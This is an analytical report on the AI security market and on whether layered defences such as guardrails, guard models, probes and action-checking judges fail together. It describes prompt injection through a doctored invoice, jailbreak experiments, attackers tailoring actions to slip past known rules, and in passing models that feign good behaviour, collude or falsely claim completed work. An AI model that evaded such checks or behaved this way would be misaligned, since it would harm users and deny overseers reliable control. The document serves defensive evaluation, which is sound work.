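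*AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reported that security budgets grew by only 5% in a survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. About seven in ten security chiefs in the survey called AI their top priority for new spending. Specialist products therefore had to compete for a small amount of new money, often against features in a suite the customer already owned.

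More organisations are trying to limit how many suppliers they use. The research firm ETR (2026) surveyed 517 security leaders and found that the share expecting to add vendors had fallen from 51% in 2024 to 35% in 2026. Yet protection for language models and generative AI led their plans for budget growth, with 59% intending to spend more on it. Both findings can hold if many of these leaders buy the protection from a supplier they already have.

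Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals, and 37% said their main direction for AI security over the next year was to consolidate around their existing platform vendors. Another 20% favoured the best specialist tools, 18% were waiting, 13% were building their own and 12% were relying on service companies. Check Point, which supported the survey, sells an integrated suite and presents the result as a move towards consolidation. But nearly two-thirds of respondents chose another answer, and those who are consolidating may still keep one or two specialist products.

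### Gaps between products and AI providers

These surveys rarely cover why organisations keep several suppliers, so the reasons have to be inferred partly from how the products work and what customers stand to gain.

The most common reason is probably that no single product does everything. Yu and Zeltser's catalogue sorts products into a grid of eight kinds of AI asset and six security functions, such as protecting, detecting and recovering. In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser (2026) notes that products cluster in some of the 48 cells and are sparse in others. A bank with a good guardrail may have nothing that monitors its assistant's credentials, and its guardrail vendor may not sell such a product. The bank can then buy one from another vendor to fill the gap. For some gaps no product exists, and Zeltser advises organisations to assign staff to those.

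A second vendor's product may also fail to fill a gap in the customer's AI security. Zeltser (2026) warns in *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product* that a product may duplicate something the customer already owns, or may use AI to protect an ordinary network instead of protecting AI. He suggests naming the asset that the product protects. If the bank names its laptops, the product may be useful, but it won't help with the invoice.

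Organisations that use several AI providers have another reason to seek complementary coverage. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, finds that more organisations are using several models, mostly from a small group of providers. The bank might run its assistant on one company's model, give its programmers a coding tool built on another, and use office software that includes a third. Each provider's built-in controls cover its own service. If the bank wants one rule about account numbers to apply everywhere, it has to set it separately with each provider or add a layer of its own, such as a gateway. In IBM's 2026 survey, executives ranked the difficulty of integrating security controls across several AI providers as the biggest obstacle to sharing responsibility for security with them.

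The bank's own guardrail may check the same prompt as the provider's built-in filter. This redundancy may be useful, because testers have repeatedly got past the safeguards that AI developers build into their models.

### Purchases by different departments

Some organisations end up with several vendors because several departments buy security products. At the bank, the developers of the assistant might pay for red teaming from the project's budget, while the security department buys usage control for the staff, which complements the red teaming.

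Teams that buy separately can also end up with redundant products by accident. A developer may build a free guardrail into the assistant without knowing that the security department has bought another for the gateway. Both then check every prompt, but nobody chose them for their different strengths or tested them together.

Responsibility for AI security is divided. The head of security or the central security team was primarily accountable in fewer than half of the organisations in Yu and Zeltser's survey. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no main owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable. IBM's 2026 survey found that different executives hold the main responsibility for the security, technology and AI budgets, though with some overlap. It is plausible that organisations with divided budgets buy from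 more vendors, but neither survey tested this.

The division may also leave a gap that neither department notices. Employees outside engineering now use AI to write small programs, often without the checks that professional developers' code has to pass. Yu and Zeltser's respondents reported having AI-generated code more often than any other AI asset, but fewer than half of the organisations with it had a dedicated control. Almost no respondents named AI-generated code as their main worry. Zeltser thinks they may trust their existing code-security tools or may not have thought much about the matter.

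### Slow integration after acquisitions

A platform vendor's customers may still need a specialist while the vendor integrates a company it has bought. After Cato bought Aim, for example, Aim's functions were not due to appear in Cato's own service for several months. A bank launching an assistant in that period could buy a guardrail from another vendor or go without one.

Ramdas, in *Platforms vs Pioneers*, recommends a mixture of start-up and platform products for this reason. He argues that start-ups can quickly supply a control for an urgent risk, while platforms suit companies that already use AI widely and want consistent rules. A platform's integrations may not keep pace with a company's use of AI, but he also says that evaluating the many start-ups takes a lot of staff time. Ramdas works for Trace3, a technology reseller that can earn money from either kind of product.

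After an acquisition, customers may get less integration than the word "platform" suggests. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen said that some vendors give acquired products a common design but keep their different names and login screens, according to ITWeb's *Countering cyber tool sprawl with security platforms* (2026). She also pointed out that having fewer vendors does not necessarily mean having fewer tools. If a bank replaces three suppliers with one suite of five modules, its security staff may have more work even though its purchasing department has less.

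A specialist product bought to fill a temporary gap in a platform complements it at first, but becomes redundant if the platform vendor releases its own version before the specialist's contract ends. The bank could use the overlap to run both products on the same traffic and compare them before choosing which to keep.

### Bargaining power and the loss of a supplier

A second supplier can also help a customer negotiate. If the bank already runs another company's guardrail on an internal system, it can credibly threaten to move the public assistant to that guardrail when the current supplier's contract comes up for renewal. This requires redundant capacity, meaning that both products can do the same job. They do not have to check the same traffic, and if they don't, the bank gains no extra protection against any one attack.

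Platform vendors have been willing to pay for consolidation. In 2024 Palo Alto Networks offered deferred payments and other incentives to customers who moved more of their security to its products, according to CFO Dive. A customer has more leverage to negotiate such terms before it gives up its alternatives. Mellen said some vendors use their strength in one market to sell the rest of their platform, then charge extra for features such as more detailed activity data. However, splitting purchases between two suppliers can mean losing a bundled discount. Without figures for the extra charges and the lost discounts, it is unclear which are usually larger.

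The acquisitions of 2024 and 2025 gave customers another reason to keep an alternative supplier. A small supplier can run out of money, and a company that buys it can raise the price or discontinue the product. Using two suppliers reduces the damage only if the second can take over quickly. The bank would need to have already connected the second product to its assistant, translated its rules and checked the results, which is much of the work of running both. Fear of closure can also be a reason to consolidate with a large platform vendor, which is less likely to close but may still drop an individual product.

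### The case for one platform

An attack often leaves evidence in several products. For the doctored invoice, the guardrail might record a suspicious sentence, the gateway a call to the model, and the address tool a change to an account. If the products come from three vendors, an analyst has to match times and customer numbers across three systems. On a well-integrated platform, the three records could appear as one incident, and a rule could freeze the account before anyone looked at the incident.

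Under Forrester's definition, the controls in a platform must share one interface and one underlying data model, so they all record events in the same form. Mellen regards the data model as the key to automation. She also lists faster deployment, less maintenance, lower training costs and bundled discounts among the possible benefits of a platform. BCG found that organisations with mature security programmes consolidated mainly to reduce complexity, while less mature ones were more interested in cost and better products.

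IBM and Palo Alto Networks have published the most prominent evidence for platforms. They and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 executives in 21 industries and 18 countries between July and September 2024, according to IBM (2025). The executives' organisations had an average of 83 security tools from 29 vendors, and 52% of the executives called complexity the biggest obstacle to their security operations.

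IBM measured consolidation with what it calls a platformization index. Executives rated their own organisations on four points:

- how large a part consolidation played in their security strategy
- how consolidated their tools were
- how well and how regularly they removed outdated tools
- how far they had adopted platforms

The index is the simple average of the four ratings. On average, organisations with high scores detected incidents 72 days sooner and contained them in 84 fewer days. CFO Dive gives the first figure as 74 days, but the study and IBM's press release both give 72. High scorers also reported an average return of 101% on their security investment, compared with 28% for organisations that had not yet adopted the approach.

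These differences are large, but the study cannot show that platforms caused them, because it compares different organisations at one time instead of following the same ones before and after they consolidate. The organisations that adopted platforms may have differed from the rest in other ways that affect how quickly they find an intruder.

Staffing is one possible explanation for the gap. Suppose that well-staffed security teams take 100 days to detect an incident and understaffed teams take 190, whether or not they use a platform. If 90% of the organisations on platforms are well staffed, their average is 109 days. If only 10% of the organisations without platforms are well staffed, their average is 181 days. The difference is 72 days, the same as in the study, even though platforms have no effect in this example.

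The index makes such a problem more likely. Regularly removing outdated tools is as much a sign of a well-run security department as of a platform, and a well-run department would probably detect incidents sooner with any set of products. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a team dealing with a serious breach may have to put off replacing its tools.

The same executives also supplied the ratings and the results, and any who had championed a move to a platform may have been generous about both. In the study, 96% of executives who had adopted platforms called security a source of value, against 8% of those who had not, but enthusiasm may explain part of that gap. Returns on security spending are especially hard to estimate because they depend on the cost of breaches that did not happen.

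IBM says its index "explains" 48% of the variation in returns. In statistics, this means only that the index and returns move together, with a correlation of about 0.7 if IBM compared them directly. It does not rule out these other explanations.

Both sponsors had a commercial interest in the results, since Palo Alto Networks sells platforms and IBM sells consulting services to companies that adopt them. This gives readers less reason to trust choices they cannot check, such as the wording of the questions, though it does not make the figures wrong. The press release also reports that 41% of executives blamed fragmented security for higher purchasing costs, but in the study this is 41% of those who had not adopted platforms.

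A stronger test would follow organisations for a year or two before and after they moved to a platform, and compare them with similar organisations that kept their existing tools. The 2026 follow-up is also cross-sectional. It includes a case study of TELUS Digital, an outsourcing company that cut its response time to security incidents by 65% with automated workflows. The case study compares one company over time, but TELUS Digital had also upgraded its firewalls and added a new cloud security tool, and the sponsors chose the example. Ian Swanson, who sold Protect AI to Palo Alto Networks, co-wrote the follow-up.

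The original survey also provides little evidence about AI security products. It ended in September 2024, seven months before Palo Alto Networks launched Prisma AIRS, and most of the 83 tools would have protected ordinary computers and networks. A platform may well make sense for a company with a small security team, which can't investigate alerts in six systems. IBM's study sets the sensible condition that the platform be at least as secure as the separate products it replaces. The bank could test this by running the same doctored invoices through both.

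### The costs of running several products

Each additional check can slow the assistant down. Suppose that answering one question takes five calls to the model, and that two guardrails each take a tenth of a second to check each call. They add a second if they run one after the other. Running them at the same time halves the delay, but this isn't always possible with products from different vendors. For example, the first guardrail may have to mask account numbers before the second receives the text.

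A control that slows people down can also protect less. In the Check Point survey, 42% of respondents said employees bypassed controls that got in their way, and only 24% said their network security tools could fully inspect AI traffic without affecting performance. A bank employee who has to wait for two browser extensions to check a document may send it to a chatbot from her own phone, which neither extension covers.

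Several products also produce more alerts than one. The doctored invoice could trigger one alert in the guardrail, another in the gateway and a third in the monitoring product, and an analyst may open three investigations before realising they concern the same upload. CFO Dive reports that security teams increasingly complain that dozens of tools flood them with false alerts.

False refusals can add up too. The guardrail in the earlier example wrongly blocked 1% of the bank's 20,000 legitimate requests a day, or 200. If the bank adds a second guardrail with the same rate and blocks whatever either one flags, it will wrongly block 200 requests a day if both make the same mistakes, 400 if their mistakes never overlap, and about 398 if their mistakes are unrelated. The bank could instead block only what both flag, but then an attack gets through whenever either one misses it.

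Policies can conflict as well. The security department might approve a new model in the gateway but forget to allow it in the usage control product, so that the bank's application can use the model but its staff cannot. Or a guardrail might mask an account number that the assistant needs to look up a balance. Whenever the bank changes a rule, someone has to change it in each product and check that the versions still agree. In the Check Point survey, 67% of organisations reported fragmented security policies across their cloud services and their own data centres, though older tools also cause much of this. Disconnected tools were named as the main barrier by 16% of respondents, behind poor visibility at 28% and a lack of skills at 25%.

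Using several products makes it harder to establish who should have stopped a successful attack. If the invoice causes the assistant to change a customer's address, the guardrail vendor can blame the bank for giving the assistant too many permissions. The permission system's vendor can reply that the request came from an authorised assistant, and the model's provider can point out that the bank chose the filters. Each may be right about its own product. In IBM's 2026 survey, four in ten executives described their arrangements for sharing security responsibility with AI providers as minimally effective or not effective. When asked who was mainly responsible for making agents work together and scale across the organisation, 29% named the organisation itself, 17% said all parties shared the responsibility and 16% were unsure.

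Unclear responsibility inside the organisation may matter more, since the bank can settle that itself. In Yu and Zeltser's survey, respondents whose organisations had not established who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose security chief was accountable. The group without clear accountability was small, and an organisation that has barely started on AI security would probably lack both an owner and controls. Zeltser recommends deciding first who is accountable, then naming an owner for each protective task. At the bank, one person would be responsible for checking what happens to a doctored invoice across all the vendors' products.

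## Whether layered defences fail together: measurements of 2025 and 2026

A second guardrail helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. The usual argument for buying one, set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that if layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is the product of the shares that each one misses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the extreme case of ten safety measures that each fail one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always failed on the same occasions, the figure would be one in ten, the same as for a single measure.

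Two layers are independent if the second is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the first missed it. Few researchers measured this for AI systems until 2025 and 2026. They found that language models, even those from different companies, make many of the same mistakes. The few results for pairs of different kinds of control are more encouraging.

### Two layers facing the same attack

Suppose the bank sends 1,000 doctored invoices to two guardrails, and both check every invoice. Let p₁ be the share that the first guardrail misses and p₂ the share that the second misses. Score each guardrail 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is then the share that both miss, minus p₁·p₂. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two scores, and the standard deviation of a score that is always 0 or 1 is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging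 gives the joint failure rate:

share missed by both = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this identity for a pair of safeguards. The multiplication argument keeps only the p₁·p₂ term, which is correct when ρ is zero. A positive ρ means the guardrails tend to miss the same invoices, and a negative ρ means each tends to catch what the other misses.

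If the first guardrail misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 20%, p₁·p₂ is 2% and the square root is 0.12. With independent failures, 20 of the 1,000 invoices get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the correction adds 6 percentage points and 80 get past both. The second guardrail still helps, but it stops only 20 of the 100 invoices that the first lets through, rather than the 80 the bank would expect if failures were independent. A product that catches 80% of attacks in a vendor's test may therefore catch only 20% of those that get past the bank's first guardrail.

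In this example ρ cannot exceed about 0.67, because the two guardrails together cannot miss more than the 10% that the better one misses alone. This maximum falls as the two miss rates move apart, so a very strong layer and a very weak one can show a correlation close to zero even when everything that gets past the strong layer also gets past the weak one.

The formula also gives an average over a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who finds one of the 20 invoices that get past both guardrails can send it again.

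### Legitimate requests

Adding filters can also block more legitimate requests, because a request is blocked if any one filter rejects it. If three filters wrongly block 2%, 3% and 4% of legitimate requests and their errors are independent, a request passes all three with probability 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 91.3%, so together they block about 8.7%. Whether or not the errors are independent, the total is at least 4%, the strictest filter's own rate, and at most 9%, which occurs when none of the errors overlap.

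Correlated errors are an advantage when filters wrongly block legitimate requests, because fewer customers are affected. If three filters all block the same genuine letter about moving house, they inconvenience one customer instead of the three affected when each filter blocks a different letter. A bank that picks products because their results differ will probably catch more attacks but also refuse more legitimate requests.

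These limits assume that each filter handles a request as it would alone. If one layer rewrites the text before the next layer receives it, the total can exceed 9%.

### Hard cases and the theory of design diversity

Engineers met the same problem decades ago, when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) summarises the theory that grew out of this work. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that versions written in isolation can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for every team.

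Two guardrails can fail together more often than their overall miss rates suggest, even if they share no code, data or staff. Suppose that 90% of attacks use plain wording and 10% use subtle wording, and that each guardrail misses 5% of the plain attacks and 55% of the subtle ones, or 10% overall. If their failures are independent within each group, both guardrails miss 0.25% of the plain attacks and about 30% of the subtle ones, which comes to 3.25% of all attacks. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 1%.

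Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions built by deliberately different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. In the example, the bank could replace the second guardrail with one that misses 11% of the plain attacks and only 1% of the subtle ones. That product also misses 10% overall, so its advertised miss rate would be no better. But the pair would now miss only 0.55% of attacks, compared with 1% if the two products failed independently. A buyer should hope to find pairs like this, though the theory gives no estimate of how common they are.

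Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Working separately, 27 programmers at two universities wrote versions of the same missile-interception program, which were then run on a million random test cases. The versions failed together significantly more often than chance would produce. Later work by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, credited by Alotaibi and Ahmed, modelled how far a redundant system's reliability depends on these coincident failures rather than on the quality of each part. Littlewood and Strigini applied the argument to security in 2004. In security, an opponent can make the layers fail together by looking for whatever they have in common.

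### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed applied these ideas to language models in August 2026. They used two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, which anyone can download, and 100 kinds of harmful request that a model should refuse. Their attacks involved no doctored documents, only jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its makers trained it to withhold.

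Each model had seven safeguards. Two were filters for statistically unusual text: a likelihood filter, which measured how improbable the wording was according to the model, and an anomaly filter, which examined only surface features of the text. A guard model, a separate language model, classified prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Two probes read the model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. A fixed instruction encouraged the model to refuse. A voting method ran several slightly altered copies of the prompt through the model and returned an answer from the majority.

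Much of the paper is about keeping apart three quantities that researchers often confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability.** Testers attack each safeguard separately, with attacks made for that safeguard, and compare which harmful requests succeed.
- **Shared failure on one prompt.** Testers give both safeguards the same prompt and record whether both let it through. The joint failure formula applies to this quantity.
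- **Remaining risk.** Testers attack the assembled system and count how often they succeed. The bank would face this in practice.

Measuring whether two filters are vulnerable on the same requests doesn't show whether a single prompt can beat both. For example, a tester might beat each filter on all 100 requests, but only with attacks that the other filter would have stopped. Both filters are then vulnerable on every request, but no single prompt has beaten both. Only an attack on the assembled system can show whether a new prompt could.

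#### Separate attacks on each safeguard

As a baseline for shared vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much the attack's results agreed without any safeguards. Because the attack involves chance, they ran it three times on the unprotected Vicuna model and compared the runs. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.62. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, and every run tended to succeed on those.

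No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishably above 0.62. Five of the 21 pairs were higher, but by at most 0.026, and the three comparisons behind the 0.62 figure ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Controlling for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association among the 15 pairs without the guard model, which is Eckhardt and Lee's effect again. The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment gave no reason to attribute this to any particular pairing of mechanisms.

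The six pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11, but this does not prove that the paired defences miss different attacks. The guard model let through only 3% of attacks and the likelihood filter 72%, and with rates so far apart their correlation ρ cannot exceed about 0.11. The measured value was 0.11, so the figures suggest that almost everything that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

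#### The same prompts for every safeguard

The second comparison tested all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked any prompts, so both returned the unprotected model's answers. Four of the seven safeguards did this for nearly every prompt. A customer who saw only the correlations might blame overlapping designs, when the problem was that most of the safeguards did almost nothing against this attacker.

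#### Attacks on the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed used separate tests of each safeguard to predict the remaining risk of each combination, counting a harmful request as a success only if it had succeeded against every safeguard alone. They then compared the prediction with the result for the assembled combination. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, which answered 74% of the harmful requests when it had no safeguard.

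| Combination | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal instruction | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Anomaly filter and voting method | 65% | 59% | 66% |

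The guard model provided nearly all the protection in the full set, where the rates were too low for a useful comparison. The other five combinations performed worse than predicted. None of the four pairs outperformed its better safeguard alone, so the extra safeguard added delay and false refusals with no measurable benefit. Six safeguards together outperformed the best of the six by about 7 percentage points, compared with the 17 predicted from separate tests.

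Multiplying the six separate success rates gives about 14%, a far more optimistic figure than the 57% measured. Part of the gap arises because the same model answers behind every safeguard, so the multiplication counts the model's own refusals six times.

The results for legitimate requests were worse. When tested separately on 100 harmless requests, the seven safeguards refused 60 between them. The total would have been 81 if their refusals had been independent, so the safeguards overlapped in what they wrongly refused. The assembled system refused 83, including those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads or how it answers, and combining them produced refusals that neither produced separately.

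Ordinary requests, such as a customer asking a bank for her balance, would trigger far fewer alarms than the 83% measured here. The 100 test requests are harmless counterparts to the harmful ones and deliberately resemble them, and even the unprotected model refused 8% of them. The gap between 60% and 83% is more informative than either number, because both were measured on the same requests.

#### How far the results reach

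The safeguards ranked differently under a second kind of attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. The guard model let through 19% instead of 3%, while six of the seven safeguards looked stronger. A bank that had tested only against the first kind of attack and kept only the guard model would have relied on the layer whose protection depended most on the kind of attack. Under the second attack, too, no pair of safeguards was clearly above the level found without safeguards.

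Llama-2 was harder to attack. With no safeguard, only about 15 of the 100 harmful requests succeeded, too few for stable correlations. The combination of six safeguards again let through more attacks than expected from testing each one separately, 6.3% rather than 1.3%. The full set of seven stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused all 100 harmless requests, half of which Llama-2 refused even with no safeguard.

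Both models are small and date from 2023. The safeguards were research versions that Alotaibi and Ahmed configured themselves, not commercial products, and the experiment covered only single-message jailbreaks, not prompt injections. An automated grader decided most of the outcomes. When a human reader relabelled the doubtful ones, individual rates moved by up to 6 points, but the conclusion about pairs did not change. The study therefore doesn't show how two current guardrails would perform together at a bank. But its results are a good reason to distrust any figure for a combined system calculated from separate tests, since such figures were too optimistic about attacks wherever the data could show a difference, and about refusals as well.

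### Shared weaknesses in how models are trained

The model's own training is also a layer of defence, because a well-trained assistant may ignore the hidden line in the invoice even when every filter has missed it. In October 2025, Dung and Mai examined whether alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make models behave as intended, would fail under the same conditions as one another. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might cause failure.

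The three methods that are cheapest to adopt could fail for almost all the same reasons. These methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model; the same technique with an AI doing the rating; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's judgement, all three could fail if capabilities grow very fast or very far, if a model learns early to feign good behaviour, if narrow retraining causes widespread bad behaviour, if checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, or if the model carries the wrong lesson from training into new situations. The two methods that use AI supervisors could also fail if AI systems collude.

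Other combinations looked more promising, such as debate with representation engineering. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, could expose feigned good behaviour but is open to collusion. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The only weakness that Dung and Mai firmly assign to both is that the model can carry the wrong lesson into new situations.

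This is reasoned opinion rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some entries in their summary table are unsettled. For example, the table lists one method, iterated amplification, as not at risk of deception or collusion, but they write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. They are also concerned with catastrophes caused by very capable systems, rather than with incidents such as a changed postal address. Their argument is still a reason for caution about treating two providers' models as separate layers. If both providers rely on the same few training methods, the models may share weak points that no filter vendor can see.

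### What a different vendor's name is worth

Ghanem considers buying two guardrails from different companies weak evidence that they are independent. Companies train their models on overlapping public text, adapt them from common base models and check them against the same tests. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share, including training data, model ancestry and the software around the model, and changing vendors addresses only one of the six and part of another.

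Ghanem's evidence includes an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Two experiments with AI-written software in 2026 measured the overlap in failures directly.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the programmers. The study used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screening test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Even so, when three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and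 more than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

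The pattern also appears outside code. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If that trend continues, replacing both guardrails with more accurate ones could reduce what each misses but make the remaining misses more alike.

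Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models with correlated errors is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation of r are worth k ÷ (1 + (k−1)r) independent votes, which is about 2.2 for this panel. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

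None of these three experiments tested a security product. They also combined answers by majority vote, whereas a layered defence usually blocks whatever any one layer flags, so their figures can't be applied to a pair of guardrails. Kohli's questions included many on which people disagree, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been defensible readings.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides a closer test. It studies controls that check an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Several language models judged each of 1,119 actions, 560 of which a control should block. Two judges from the same vendor each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the dangerous actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. By the joint failure formula, this is a correlation of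 about 0.43.

Yang also expresses the result as a number of layers. Two independent judges that each missed 10.5% would count as 2.0 layers, and two identical ones as 1.0. This pair counted as 1.3. A DeepSeek model paired with an OpenAI model also came to about 1.3, and Yang reports no advantage from mixing vendors among the pairs with reliable records. All the judges were general-purpose chat models, so a small classifier that a security company has trained only to spot injections might behave differently.

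Ghanem advises measuring each pair, and measuring it again after every model update. For an AI system that writes software and another that checks it, Ghanem divides the rate at which flaws escape both by the rate expected if the two failed independently. The same ratio works for two guardrails. It is 4 in the example where 8% of invoices got past both instead of the expected 2%, and nearly 5 for Yang's two judges. Ghanem's larger claim, that AI systems which build, defend and attack software would all fail together, is still a hypothesis and is labelled as one in the paper.

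### Different kinds of control

A bank could pair its guardrail with conventional program checkers or mathematical proofs instead of a second language model. These methods cover only some faults, but Ghanem argues that they can provide real independence for those faults because they don't share a language model's tendencies.

Yang's experiment supports the first half of that argument. Yang also tested 174 fixed rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the text of a proposed action. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules and any of the four main judges. Adding the rules to a panel of three judges caught more dangerous actions than adding a fourth judge.

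Yang also set a stricter test in advance for declaring the rules and the judges independent, but the data did not pass it, mostly because there were too few cases that both missed to measure precisely. On another research team's collection of dangerous scripts, every control missed most cases, and pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. Hard cases accounted for most of the overlap.

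An independent layer also adds little protection if it is weak. The rules were not written for cloud services, and they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions involving those services. A layer with that record lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. An extra pack of cloud rules reduced the rules' misses by a fifth, which a vendor could truthfully advertise, but it would not make the bank safer, because every panel of three judges already caught the cases it fixed.

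The judges could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it, so some of the results depend on whether a referral counts as catching the action. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure applies to a bank whose staff read the referrals in time, and the higher one to a bank where nobody does.

Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the controls. An attacker who knows the 174 rules can write an action that matches none of them, and may then need to get past only the judge.

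A permission limit should be harder to get round than a list of text patterns, because it applies however an attacker words the invoice. It fails when the bank has granted too much or set the limit up wrongly, so it probably shares fewer causes of failure with a text filter than a second text filter would. Direct evidence for this is missing. Yang lists such controls among those the experiment did not test, and the safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed studied were all meant to stop harmful answers, not to restrict actions.

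A guardrail and a permission limit can also fail together without sharing anything. Suppose that half of 1,000 doctored invoices try to change an address and the other half try to make the assistant give a false answer about a payment. The permission limit stops every address change and none of the false answers. If the guardrail misses 10% of both kinds, 50 attacks succeed, as expected if the two defences fail independently. But the guardrail might miss only 2% of the address changes and 18% of the false answers, perhaps because a false statement looks less like an instruction. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but 90 attacks succeed. An attacker who understands the permission limit will send only invoices that try to produce false answers, so the bank will be relying on the guardrail alone.

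The people who set up the controls can also cause them to fail together. Ron and colleagues traced many shared failures to the specification that every program had followed. A bank writes a kind of specification when it decides whom its assistant should trust. If the designers treat everything in a signed-in customer's session as the customer's own instruction, the guardrail will not check the invoice and the address tool will accept the change, even though both are working as configured.

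## Acquisitions of testing and agent-security companies, 2026

Most of the specialist companies acquired in 2025 filtered the text going into and out of language models, or controlled what employees typed into them. In 2026 buyers turned to products that test how agents behave, record what they do, limit their credentials or shut them down.

An agent with valid credentials can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. Suppose a customer asks her bank's assistant to pay her builder if she hasn't already done so. The assistant overlooks a pending payment and sends the money again. A guardrail that looks for injections detects nothing, because her message is harmless and the invoice contains no hidden instructions. The payment tool accepts the request because it is valid and comes from an assistant the bank has authorised.

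Otto (2026) points out in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* that agents with valid credentials and approved tools can also ignore instructions or claim to have completed work they haven't. Conventional security tests suit programs that behave predictably. An agent may handle a bill correctly one day and wrongly the next, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it is reliable. The bank would have to test the assistant many times, keep a record of its steps after launch, and limit the damage one wrong decision can do.

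### Control over agents' credentials

Several of the largest purchases were of identity companies, whose products track who or what may use each system. The industry calls the credentials that software uses "machine identities" or "non-human identities." A developer might give the bank's assistant a key that lets it make payments for every customer. An identity product can find that key, record who is responsible for it, and help the bank replace it with a narrower one that expires after a few minutes. Even with the narrower key, the assistant could still pay the builder twice, because the bank lets it make payments.

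Check Point announced on 12 February that it was buying Cyata, which discovers a company's agents and controls what they can do, according to the *Cybersecurity Quarterly Market Review* (2026) by Momentum Cyber, an investment bank that advises on cybersecurity deals. Check Point bought Cyclops and Rotate at the same time, and the three companies cost $150 million together. Cyclops and Rotate do more general security work, so Cyata presumably cost much less than that. All three are Israeli, and Curry (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* that the purchases felt more like local consolidation than the other deals of early 2026 did.

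Cisco announced a larger purchase on 4 May, paying $400 million for Astrix, which secures the identities of agents, applications and machines. Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) puts Astrix's revenue over the previous year at $25 million, so the price was 16 times revenue. In January, CrowdStrike had paid $740 million for the identity company SGNL, which had 57 employees. CrowdStrike therefore paid about $13 million per employee, compared with about $5 million when Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI.

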